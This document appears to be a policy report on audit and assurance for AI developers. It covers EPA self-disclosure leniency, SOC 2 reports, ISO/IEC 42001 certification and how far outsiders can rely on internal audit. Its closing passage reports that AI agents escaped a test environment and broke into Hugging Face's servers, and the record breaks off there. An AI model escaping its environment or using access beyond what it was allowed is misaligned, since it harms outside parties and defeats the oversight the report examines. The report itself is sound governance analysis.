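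In 2010 the two researchers also reported that facilities were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when regulators watched them closely, and also when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. A regulator that becomes friendlier but inspects less may therefore receive fewer disclosures, even if its terms are generous.

Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations from 1997 to 2003. Some had shipped hazardous waste to unauthorised sites or failed to install legally required pollution controls. Others had committed what regulators call paperwork violations, which include failing to report emissions of toxic chemicals.

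In a 2004 follow-up study, Pfaff and Sanchirico examined the cases filed under the policy. They found that it had encouraged companies to discover and disclose violations, but that these were minor compared with the ones the EPA found itself. They suggested that the policy was a "bad deal" for companies when the violations were significant.

That fits the worked example if serious violations are expensive to repair or likely to lead to lawsuits. But the two sets of violations would differ even if every company reported everything it found, because inspectors probably go where they expect serious trouble, while a company's audit covers everything down to the labels on the drums.

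The EPA's exclusions could also discourage companies from reporting serious violations. From 1995 to 2020, the agency refused leniency because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times. One case involved an employee's death, and another involved an evacuation of the surrounding area. This low number doesn't show that serious violations were rare, because a company that knows it won't qualify has little reason to apply.

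### Are disclosers better behaved afterwards?

If a company's disclosures reliably showed that it checks itself well, the EPA could rely on those checks and inspect the company less. Toffel and Short studied facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Their 2007 draft found that facilities that disclosed violations had better compliance records afterwards, and that regulators inspected them less, especially if their earlier records were clean.

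The two findings are hard to separate because an inspector who visits less often, or is more forgiving, will record fewer violations even if the factory hasn't changed. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, the next draft by Toffel and Short (2008), also used abnormal events that released toxic pollution, which should depend less on how often inspectors visit. These events declined on average at facilities that had committed to police themselves, but the researchers found evidence of this decline only at facilities with clean past records.

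*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) concludes that companies that reported their own violations improved and that the enforcement relief they received seemed warranted. But the policy may not have caused the improvement. For example, hiring a good environmental manager might lead a factory to start auditing, report what it finds and pollute less.

### The dispute over state audit laws

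Many companies thought the EPA's offer was too small, and some states went further. By 2000, Colorado and 20 other states had passed laws that made environmental audits privileged to some degree. Some of these states also offered immunity from penalties for violations that companies found and corrected. Members of Congress also repeatedly proposed federal protections.

Supporters of immunity could point to Coors, since few companies would copy its review if they expected a $1 million fine as a result. Opponents worried that immunity would give companies less reason to prevent violations.

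Guerrero and Innes tested both arguments with data on industries in different states from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution and government enforcement activity, which they attribute to more self-auditing. Sweeping immunity increased both pollution and inspections. This is some of the best evidence that legal protection can lead companies to audit themselves, although the researchers inferred the auditing from changes in pollution and enforcement. States that passed these laws may also have differed from the others in ways that affected pollution.

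### Could the same approach work for AI?

A policy like the EPA's would need a defined violation, a penalty to reduce and a real chance of detection. In the earlier example, the bioweapons filter that fails in long conversations is a safety problem, but its developer might not have broken a specific rule. Such a rule might require the filter to block 99% of a standard set of dangerous questions in conversations of up to 100 messages. The developer's internal auditors would then know when they had found a violation, and the time allowed for reporting it could start.

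The reporting deadline would need to be chosen carefully. In the filter example, the product team had known about the problem for two months, so the developer would already have missed the EPA's 21-day limit. A limit like that usefully pushes engineers to speak up, but it also gives managers a reason not to report an old problem once the auditors find it.

AISI cannot fine companies, but the AI Office could offer lower fines for self-reported violations. It would also have to decide which reports count as voluntary, since some AI laws already require developers to report serious incidents.

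The chance of detection varies widely between AI safety failures. An outsider might well discover that a filter fails in long conversations, because anyone with an account can test it. Almost nobody outside the company could discover that a former employee's account still has access to the model weights. Suppose the chance of detecting such an account is 1%, and the developer has gained $20,000 by not checking its accounts. Under the EPA's terms, the gravity-based penalty would have to exceed $1.98 million for disclosure to be cheaper than silence. A government could set such a penalty, but it might do better to raise the chance of detection by inspecting access logs or protecting whistleblowers.

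Copying the EPA's exclusions would also defeat much of the purpose of leniency, because government evaluators need to hear about dangerous failures quickly. The EPA gives no leniency for violations that may have created an imminent and substantial danger, and a broken bioweapons filter could easily fall into that category. It would probably be better to offer a smaller penalty reduction for such failures, on the condition that the developer reports within a day or two and restricts the model until it has fixed the problem.

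An evaluator should also be careful about testing a developer less because it has reported its own failures. The 2008 results support less testing for companies that already have a good record, but many AI developers haven't been inspected often enough to have a record.

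## Can one auditor's report on controls serve many readers?

One report can serve many readers if they want to know roughly the same thing. Suppose the retailer pays an outside company to run its payroll. The payroll company has 500 customers, including the retailer, and each customer's external auditor wants to know whether the wages are right. If every auditor took up 40 hours of its staff's time a year, the payroll company would spend 20,000 hours answering questions about the same few controls. Instead, it can hire one accountant to examine those controls and write a report for all 500 customers.

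Auditors call the payroll company a service organisation. According to IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions*, the board started work on an international standard for such reports in 2006 because companies were using service organisations more. It wanted the reports to count as evidence in the customers' own audits.

Unlike the payroll company's internal auditors, the accountant is independent of the company. But the company chooses and pays the accountant, and decides which parts of its business the report covers.

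### SOC 1, SOC 2 and SOC 3

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main professional body for US accountants, has three kinds of System and Organization Controls (SOC) report:

| Report | What it covers | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Controls that affect customers' accounts, such as the calculation of wages | Customers and their auditors |
| SOC 2 | Controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Customers and others who know enough to understand it, often under a confidentiality agreement |
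| SOC 3 | The same subjects as SOC 2, in a short summary | Anyone |

CLA's *New SOC 2 Report Framework Addresses Emerging Risks* (2019) explains that SOC 2 and SOC 3 use the same criteria. But a SOC 3 report leaves out the individual tests and their results, so its readers can't see which tests failed.

SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports also come in two types. A Type 1 report covers whether controls are suitably designed at a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually six to twelve months. For example, a company might have a rule to close the accounts of departing staff within a day. For a Type 1 report, the accountant checks that the rule makes sense and is in place. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might also pick 25 people who left during the year and check when their accounts closed. This is likely to find former employees who can still log in,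 whom the Type 1 check would probably miss.

### How should a customer read a Type 2 report?

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI developer's model to summarise patients' notes, and the developer sends the hospital a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

The hospital should first check that the report covers the product it is buying. State of AI (2026), an anonymous online guide, lists an OpenAI report that covered the company's programming interface and the business and education versions of ChatGPT, but not the Free and Plus versions. A hospital whose doctors used personal Plus accounts would have learned nothing about those accounts from the report. The report also left out processing integrity, the category that covers whether a system's processing is complete and accurate.

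The report covered January to June 2025, and the guide still listed it in April 2026, nine months after the period ended. Companies often cover such a gap with a "bridge letter", in which managers state that the controls haven't changed significantly, but no accountant examines the letter.

Next, the hospital should read the exceptions, which are the tests that failed. An accountant can give a clean opinion and still report that one of 25 former employees kept a working account for 60 days. By the calculation used for the retailer's payments, one failure in 25 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18%. The hospital would want to know whether that account gave access to patients' notes. The report usually includes the developer's explanation, but the accountant may not have tested it.

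The report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves. For example, the developer may assume that the hospital cancels the access keys of doctors who leave. If the hospital doesn't, a former doctor could read patients' notes even if every control at the developer worked.

Finally, the developer probably rents servers from a cloud company. According to Ciferi, an unsigned guide for auditors, the report can include a subcontractor's controls or carve them out. If it carves them out, the hospital has to get the cloud company's own report, which may carve out another subcontractor. A government institute worried about theft of the model weights would have the same problem, because the weights are stored on those servers.

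### How do financial auditors use these reports?

The retailer's external auditor first tries to learn from the retailer how the payroll service works. If that isn't enough, *Audit of an entity using a service organization* (2023) lists four options under the international standard ISA 402. The auditor can get a Type 1 or Type 2 report, ask the payroll company for information through the retailer, visit the payroll company, or have another auditor do the work.

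A Type 1 report can help the auditor understand the controls, but only a Type 2 report provides evidence that they worked. Before using either, the auditor must be satisfied that the accountant who wrote it is competent, is independent of the payroll company and followed adequate standards. The British version of the standard, FRC's *Audit Considerations Relating to an Entity Using a Service Organization*, also has rules for using Type 2 reports. The auditor checks:

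- whether the report covers a suitable period, and how long ago the tests ended;
- whether the tests are relevant to the retailer's accounts;
- whether the retailer operates the controls that the report expects of it.

If the report carves out a subcontractor that matters to the accounts, the auditor has to go through the same steps for the subcontractor.

ISA 610 requires the auditor to repeat some of internal audit's work, whereas ISA 402 doesn't require the auditor to repeat any of the accountant's tests. The difference is reasonable if the accountant is independent and competent. But it means that a bad report can be used in 500 audits without anyone repeating a test.

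The retailer's auditor normally can't mention the payroll report in a clean opinion on the accounts.

The PCAOB's *AS 2601*, the American standard, is similar. For a combined audit of the accounts and the controls over them, it refers auditors to AS 2201, which requires extra work if a significant time has passed since the tests. If the payroll report ends in September and the retailer's year ends in December, the auditor asks whether the payroll company has changed its controls since then. If it installed new software in November, the old tests may be of little use.

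In some industries, the outside company does the most sensitive work. CAQ (2018) gives the example of brokers that leave custody of their customers' securities to another broker.

### Using internal audit's work inside the report

The accountant who writes the report may also use the work of the payroll company's internal auditors. The international rules are in paragraphs 30 to 37 of the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3402* (2022), a local edition of the IAASB's standard on controls that affect customers' accounts. The accountant must evaluate the internal auditors' objectivity, technical competence and professional care, and whether communication with them is likely to be effective. ISA 610 used the same criteria before 2013. The accountant must also check the particular work, but repeating tests is only one of the suggested ways.

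The opinion must not mention internal audit, because the accountant alone is responsible for it. But in a Type 2 report, the section on tests must describe what the internal auditors did and how the accountant checked it. That section might show, for example, that internal auditors tested 25 departures and the accountant repeated five of the tests. Someone who read only the opinion would assume that the accountant did all the testing.

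SOC 2 reports come under the AICPA's general attestation standards, which are closer to the current ISA 610. For example, the accountant must repeat some of the internal auditors' work and can use internal auditors for direct assistance. But the AUASB says Australia's version of ISAE 3402 does not deal with direct assistance.

### What would a SOC 2 report cover at an AI developer?

SOC 2 criteria mostly concern whether a company's controls meet its own objectives and its commitments to customers. If a developer has promised only that its service will be secure and available, the accountant has little reason to ask whether the model helps people make weapons. State of AI puts model safety "entirely outside scope". That is a little too strong, because some ordinary security controls also matter for safety:

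| Control | What the existing criteria cover | What they could miss | What a new criterion could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Granting, limiting and removing access | Copies on systems outside the report's scope | A list of every copy, checked against a source other than the security team |
| Release approval | Testing and approving changes before they go live | Whether the model is too dangerous to release | Tests of the version customers will use, written limits, and a decision by someone who didn't build it |
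| Misuse monitoring | Detecting attacks on the developer's systems | Harmful requests from ordinary customers | A measured detection rate and a time limit for responding |

The match is closest for access to the weights. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes 2022 guidance on hardware inventories, data-flow diagrams, and immediately removing access when remote employees leave. An accountant following it might find the forgotten backup from the earlier example, but only if the report covers the engineering team's system.

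For release approval, the same guidance says nobody should test or approve their own changes. An accountant could confirm that a second person signed off on a new model after its tests. But if the developer's policy allowed the release of a model that had failed a test for dangerous capabilities, the accountant would still count the sign-off as a success.

Misuse monitoring needs the most new work, because a customer who logs in properly and asks for help with a pathogen isn't attacking the developer's computers. The accountant could have experts write 200 dangerous conversations and send them through ordinary accounts. If the monitoring system flags 184, it has detected 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 96%. This result applies only to conversations like those in the test, so the experts should keep them secret from the developer and write new ones each time.

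A high detection rate also isn't enough if nobody reads the alerts. Suppose customers have 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A system that flags 92% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce about 10,000 alerts a day, of which 92 are real. The report would therefore need to include how many alerts staff read and how quickly they restricted the accounts.

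A developer wouldn't have to wait for the AICPA to adopt such criteria, because a SOC 2 report can already include additional criteria. These would have to be precise enough for different accountants to reach similar conclusions, which rules out a criterion like "the model is safe".

### Will the AICPA's proposals fill the gaps?

The AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria in October 2026. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft adds guidance on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data and automated decisions. This guidance would help the hospital, but Umesh does not list tests for dangerous capabilities among its subjects.

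The AI additions are also "points of focus", which suggest what a company and its accountant should consider. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls don't have to address every point, as long as they meet the criterion as a whole. A developer could therefore receive a clean report without monitoring its models in the way the draft suggests. The AICPA did the same in its last revision, updating the points of focus but leaving the criteria unchanged (EY, 2022).

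The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. The new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies could adopt them early. If a developer waits until then and has a full year examined, its customers won't see the report until early 2029.

In November 2026, the AICPA also proposed new criteria for how companies describe their systems in SOC 2 reports (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The criteria could matter as much as the AI guidance, because readers learn from the description what the report covers and what it leaves out.

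Another option is a certification that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in October 2026. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC's own standard for AI agents (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

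Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, expects the insurance behind AIUC's standard to discipline developers faster than any framework document. An insurer loses money if it certifies careless companies, so it has a reason to be strict that an ordinary auditor lacks. But policies normally have a maximum payout, so an insurer has much less reason to worry about a disaster that would cost a thousand times that maximum, and such disasters are the risks that most concern government evaluators.

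Accountants expect to do more of this work. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* predicts that their evaluations of AI systems will resemble SOC reports in some ways. According to the New York State Society of CPAs, a joint report by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart urges accountants to help write the criteria. Accountants' experience with sampling and evidence would be useful, but few could judge whether a test of an AI system's biological weapons capabilities is hard enough.

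### Can readers trust the accountant?

In *Delve* (March 2026), the anonymous author DeepDelver accused the startup Delve of faking evidence that its customers met security standards. The author also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that the audit firms approved the reports without proper checks. Delve used AI agents to collect evidence and write reports, and one of its founders had said in January that it had more than 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats the claims as allegations but warns that companies that relied on the certifications may be liable if they are flawed.

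*The Delve Scandal*, published by Captain Compliance, which also sells compliance services, reports that the evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports, and that customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that could include a SOC 2 Type 2 report and two other standards. At $200 an hour, $15,000 would pay for 75 hours of work, or half an hour per control if the three standards involved 150 controls in total. Automation could reduce the time needed, but a low price is at least a reason to ask what the accountant did.

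A customer normally sees only its own supplier's report, so it wouldn't notice if the accountant had used the same conclusions for hundreds of other companies. The leak made it possible to compare reports across companies. The AICPA or a government could do this routinely by collecting SOC 2 reports in one confidential database and looking for copied test results.

The AICPA currently relies on peer review, in which accountants from another firm examine a sample of a firm's work. It requires reviewers to include SOC 1 and SOC 2 work if the firm does any. After the allegations, a Journal of Accountancy podcast (2026) discussed the trouble with "fast and easy" SOC reports, and the journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* described new guidance for reviewers. The AICPA also planned more oversight of these reviews from June 2026, according to the compliance firm CertPro.

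Peer review should catch a firm that invents everything, because a single file could reveal the fraud. It is less likely to catch a firm that only sometimes cuts corners. If one report in ten is bad and the reviewer reads two files at random, the chance of missing the problem is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. A full cycle of reviews also takes three years, so many customers could rely on a bad report before anyone examines the firm.

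Even an honest and careful accountant can examine only the systems the company includes in the report's scope. A developer could include its well-run business service and leave out the research systems where it keeps unreleased models. Government evaluators and large customers could prevent this by agreeing on a minimum scope that covers every copy of the weights and every model in use, including models only the developer's staff can use.

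They could also ask for shorter updates between annual reports, because a developer that releases a major model every 110 days would release about three a year. After each release, the accountant could add a few pages on whether the developer followed its approval process and how well its monitoring works on the new model.

The choice of accountant is harder to settle by agreement, because a developer can usually find a less demanding one. A government could have a public body select the accountant and require the developer to pay, much as British regulators can appoint a skilled person at a bank's expense.

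## How do ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers use a company's internal audits?

Certifiers mainly check that internal audits take place and lead to corrections. They can also use the findings to decide where to look, but no current rule expressly lets them substitute an internal auditor's tests for their own. A rule that the accreditation bodies withdrew in 2019 let certifiers of quality and environmental systems do something close to this.

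### What does the certificate cover?

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. A certificate means that an outside body found that the system meets the standard, but it doesn't mean that anyone outside the company tested a model.

The company must assess the risks of its AI, choose controls and list them in a "statement of applicability", but it sets its own level of acceptable risk. Two certified developers could therefore get the same worrying test result and make opposite decisions about release. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, NABCB, reproduces most of the certification rules. Under these rules, each certificate must state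 that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

Clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits of the company's AI management system at planned intervals. According to ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, the audits must show whether the system meets the company's own requirements and the standard's, and whether it works in practice. The company must plan the audits, choose objective and impartial auditors, report the results to the relevant managers and keep records. Under clause 9.3, top management must then review the whole system periodically, using the audit results among other evidence.

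ISO/IEC 42001 requires less of an internal audit than the IIA's or the IAASB's standards do. A company can meet clause 9.2 without a permanent audit unit or a head of audit who reports to the board. For example, it could hire a consultant for a week or have an engineer from another team do the audit. Some companies that comply would have no internal audit function that a financial auditor could use under ISA 610.

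### From stage 1 to recertification

ISO (2015), the International Organization for Standardization, sets the general rules for certifiers of management systems in ISO/IEC 17021-1. National accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow them. The Philippine *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021) and the Indian one together show where internal audit comes in:

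| Stage | Timing | What the certifier checks about internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Before the main audit | Whether the company plans and performs internal audits and management reviews |
| Stage 2 | After stage 1, at the company's sites | Internal auditing and management review, alongside the operations themselves |
| Surveillance | At least once a calendar year, starting within 12 months of the decision | Internal audits and management review again, and action on earlier problems |
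| Recertification | In the third year, before the certificate expires | Whether the whole system still works, including its record over the cycle |

A company that has never audited itself is unlikely to get past stage 1 of the certification audit. *Initial audit Stage 1*, a client guide from the certifier Brand Compliance, tells companies to complete the internal audit and management review beforehand.

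A certifier can use guidance on ISO 9001, the quality management standard, to judge the quality of a company's internal audits. The ISO 9001 Auditing Practices Group (2020) suggests looking at how competently and objectively the audits were done, how the company used risk to plan them, how far managers were involved, and what the company did with the results. These criteria resemble the tests a financial auditor applies before relying on internal audit work, but the group's papers are only advice. IAF's *ISO 9001 Auditing Practices Group* page warns that they are not definitive and may not always be consistent.

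The certifier's report must include a statement about the internal audit and management review process, with a summary of the evidence. Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

### What does ISO/IEC 42006 add?

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, adds rules for certifiers of AI management systems. Each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for four years or more. At least one year of work must have involved AI systems, and it may count toward the four. Each also needs 24 hours of audit training and recent supervised experience of at least ten audit days or three management system audits. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed.

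An auditor with one year of work on AI might be able to tell whether a developer followed its evaluation procedure, but probably could not judge the evaluation itself. The certifier can bring a technical expert, but NABCB's checklist requires an auditor to accompany the expert and bars the expert from acting as one.

The certifier calculates the audit time using a mandatory annex. It may divide the time among team members but may not reduce the total. Where needed, it must also schedule extra time to evaluate the company's response to each nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement).

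The certifier may not carry out its client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment", because it would later be judging its own work.

Before the audit, the developer must tell the certifier which records it considers too sensitive to show, such as source code or information about how well its controls work. A developer might also want to withhold internal audit reports if they describe ways around a safety filter. If the certifier can't audit the system adequately without the withheld records, the audit cannot go ahead until the two agree on access.

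### Can certifiers reduce their own testing?

The rules clearly require certifiers to audit a company's internal audit process, but don't provide for them to rely on the internal auditors' work. Suppose a developer's internal auditors have examined 40 risk assessments and found them complete. The certifier audits the process by checking whether the auditors were competent, reading their report and following up their findings. The certifier would be relying on their work if it examined five risk assessments instead of 20 because the internal auditors had already covered them.

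ISO's principles call for decisions based on "objective evidence of conformity (or nonconformity) obtained by the certification body". They also warn against trusting another person too much instead of looking for evidence. This doesn't quite ban relying on internal audits, because ISO describes the principles as guidance, not requirements, and a certifier who collects an internal audit report has arguably obtained evidence. Reviewing records is one of the methods the standard lists, along with interviews and observation.

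The general standard tells certifiers to consider "the results of any prior audits" when they set the audit time, but does not specify whether internal audits count. Once a certifier has calculated the total time for an AI management system, it cannot reduce that total on the grounds that the company's internal audits are good. It can still use their findings to choose its samples, for example by spending less time on risk assessments and more on incident response.

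ISO has an explicit rule for using another certifier's audits, but no matching rule for internal audits. The rule requires the new certifier to obtain enough evidence, such as reports and records of corrective action, and to justify any change to its audit programme.

### The old rule on greater reliance

The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which brought together the national accreditation bodies, used to let certifiers place "greater (but not total) reliance" on a company's internal audits and management reviews. The rule, set out in its document MD 3 (IAF, 2008), covered only quality and environmental management systems.

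To qualify, the certifier needed at least one full accreditation cycle of experience and special approval from its accreditation body. The company had to have met the standard for a full certification cycle, resolved every nonconformity from the previous cycle and consistently hit agreed performance targets. Its internal audits had to follow international audit guidance and cover the system as a whole. The contract had to give the certifier the right to audit more often and for longer if performance deteriorated.

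If a normal audit took 10 auditor-days, the certifier needed separate approval to plan fewer than seven. At every visit it still had to:

- audit a statistically significant number of samples to confirm that internal audit was adequate and effective;
- interview top management;
- evaluate the management review and verify that the company was meeting its targets;
- review internal audit's procedures, records and competence;
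- verify that the company had carried out its corrective actions.

The certifier also had to set criteria for watching internal auditors at work. MD 3 was therefore rather like ISA 610, in that it required the certifier to test the internal audit function, limit the use of its work and check some things directly. One weakness was that certificates could not show which method the certifier had used, so a customer couldn't know that the audit had been shorter.

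IAF (2019) withdrew MD 3 on its technical committee's recommendation, without giving a reason in the resolution. The *Technical Bulletin* (2020) from UKAS, the British accreditation body, dates the withdrawal to 31 October 2019. Certifiers had one year to move their clients to other arrangements.

The published decision to withdraw MD 3 doesn't mention any bad audits, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that reliance failed. But certifiers of AI management systems can't cite MD 3 to justify doing less work. If accreditation bodies wanted to revive the idea for AI, they could sensibly start with MD 3's requirement that a company first complete a full certification cycle. Few AI developers have done so, because ISO/IEC 42001 was only published in 2023.

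### Two releases without evaluations

Suppose a developer's policy requires a dangerous-capability evaluation before every release. The developer made 12 releases last year, counting minor versions. In January, its internal auditors compared the release log with the evaluation records and found that staff had skipped the evaluation twice. The certifier begins its stage 2 audit in March.

If the certifier ignored the internal audit report and picked four of the 12 releases at random, the chance of picking neither of the two bad ones would be:

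(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (12 × 11 × 10 × 9) ≈ 0.42

Reading the report removes that 42% chance of missing the problem. The certifier would then ask for:

- the internal auditors' evidence, including where they got the list of 12 releases;
- the developer's analysis of why staff skipped the evaluations;
- the results of late evaluations of the two models, and any restrictions that followed;
- the change meant to prevent a repeat, such as a release tool that refuses to publish a model without an evaluation record;
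- the minutes of the management review that discussed the finding;
- records of every release since January.

The certifier should also compare the list with another source, such as the public record of model versions, in case the list omits a thirteenth release.

Whether the finding blocks the certificate depends on how serious it is and what the developer has done about it. Under ISO's definitions, a nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, for example because there is significant doubt that a process is under control. Several minor failures of the same requirement can add up to a major one. Here is how a reasonable certifier might apply this:

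| What the certifier finds in March | Likely grade | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has evaluated both models and fixed the release tool, and all later releases had evaluations | No open nonconformity | None; the finding is evidence that internal audit works |
| The developer has evaluated both models and explained a one-off cause, but the tool isn't ready | Minor | The certifier can grant it after accepting a plan |
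| Managers ignored the finding, or staff have skipped a third evaluation | Major | The certifier can't grant it until it has verified the fix |
| Internal auditors reported 12 evaluations, but the certifier finds only 10 | Probably major | The same, and the certifier has reason to doubt the internal auditors' other results |

If the certifier can't verify the fix for a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending a certificate. If the developer already has a certificate, the certifier should suspend it for a serious or persistent failure.

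The treatment of minor nonconformities is fairly lenient for a fast-moving developer, because the certifier might not return for 12 months and the developer could release several more models in that time. A certifier worried about this could schedule an earlier visit or ask for the evaluation record of each release.

### Who holds the certificate?

Several large developers had announced certificates by spring 2025. Amazon's cloud division announced one in November 2024 for Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and three other services. Anthropic announced one for its AI management system in January 2025. Microsoft obtained one that March for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, which are only part of its work with AI.

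These first certificates were issued before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so the certifiers did not yet have to meet its rules on competence and audit time. Later surveillance audits could have made up for this.

A certifier must normally provide a certificate's status and scope on request. The certificate also identifies the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. A government institute should ask for that statement because it shows which controls the developer chose and which it left out. But as with a SOC 2 report, a system outside the scope could have serious problems that the certifier never saw.

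ISO also allows bodies that certify AI products to use a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate "to avoid double tests". That is reasonable for questions about the management system, such as whether the company trains its staff, but the certificate would be a poor reason to skip a test of the product.

### Does certification improve performance?

Evidence from older standards suggests modest benefits. In a 2005 paper, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, improved compliance with government regulations. David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies in 2010. Adopters of ISO 9001 were more likely to survive than similar non-adopters, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

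Both studies adjusted for selection, but matching can't remove every difference between companies that adopt the standard and those that don't. The studies also measure the effect of adopting the whole standard, so they can't show how much the internal audits contributed or whether a certifier could safely rely on them.

There is better evidence on who should pay the outsider. ISO acknowledges that income from clients could threaten a certifier's impartiality. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues changed how factories' pollution was audited. Normally, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced checks on their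 readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories reduced pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once and concerned pollution readings, not management systems. Still, it is a good reason for someone other than the developer to choose the certifier, particularly if the certifier will do less testing of its own.

### How would EU notified bodies treat a quality system?

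Notified bodies are organisations that EU governments designate to assess products before sale. Under the EU's AI Act, they assess some high-risk AI systems, mainly in biometrics, while providers of most other high-risk systems do their own assessments. A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, and later audits the quality system periodically.

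A notified body can start from the provider's own tests and ask for more. If those tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might help a provider organise its evidence, but it doesn't replace this assessment.

The AI Office oversees general-purpose models under separate rules. A developer like Anthropic would therefore deal with a notified body only if it also sold a high-risk system that needed one.

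## What would an AI developer's internal audit have to show before outsiders could rely on it?

A private assessor or government institute could use the same tests as financial auditors. It would first ask whether the work comes from an internal audit function, and then whether that function is objective, competent and disciplined.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that developers of the most capable models should have one, partly because dangerous capabilities can appear without anyone noticing. It also warns that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work.

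Many leading developers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Gomez and colleagues explain that under commitment 8, a signatory must decide and document who assesses how well it manages systemic risks, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. But the company may choose who does the work and how, and could probably give the job to its own safety team, so outsiders can't infer from a signature alone that it has an internal audit function.

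### Is it internal audit?

Suppose a developer has an "independent assurance group" of 30 people who write its dangerous-capability evaluations, run them before each release and advise on safeguards. The group reports to the head of research. Despite the group's name, the IAASB's rules would treat its evaluations as one of the company's controls, because the group operates part of the process it reports on. An assessor could test that control by checking whether the group evaluated every release last year and whether managers held back the models that failed. But the assessor couldn't use the group's scores in place of its own testing.

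The PCAOB's AS 2201, which does not apply to AI, lets external auditors use tests by any company staff who are competent and objective enough. But it requires auditors to do more of the work themselves as the risk of a control rises, and few controls carry more risk than one meant to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. An assessor who applied the standard to an AI developer might accept the internal audit group's results on whether the model writes spam, but would still do much of the biology testing itself.

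A reorganisation can make a safety team's work less like an audit. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks. According to Calcalist, existing groups took over the work, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Evaluators who work alongside the people training a model may well hear about problems sooner, but they are also harder to treat as auditors. A company that integrates them in this way therefore has more need of a separate internal audit unit to check their work.

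### Who controls the auditors' pay and jobs?

The head of internal audit should report to the board, but an assessor also needs to check who sits on it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page, points out that nine of the 11 directors of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which controls the company, also sit on the company's board. If internal auditors reported that a profitable model wasn't ready, most of the directors who heard it would also have duties to investors. That doesn't make them biased, but an assessor could ask whether the auditors can also speak privately to the two directors who serve only on the foundation's board.

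Paying the head of internal audit in shares can also threaten her objectivity. If she is due to receive $2 million of shares over four years, and a critical report delays a launch and lowers the share price by 5%, she loses $100,000. If the chief executive fires her for writing the report and she forfeits the shares, she loses all $2 million. Who can dismiss her therefore matters much more in this example than the share price. The board could pay her in cash instead, or let her keep the shares if she is dismissed, unless it finds serious misconduct.

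Gomez and colleagues want a cooling-off period for auditors who come from safety teams, and the Federal Reserve's guidance for banks sets a one-year period. A fixed period doesn't suit AI well, because an engineer who built a misuse filter could join internal audit, wait a year and find the company still using the same filter. It would be better to bar her from auditing anything she built for as long as the company uses it. The same rule should cover product work, since someone who spent two years preparing a launch may not want to find a reason to stop it.

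### Can internal auditors speak freely to outsiders?

An external auditor has to consider whether anyone restricts what internal auditors may say. A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how hard that can be to judge from outside.

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. In October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact.

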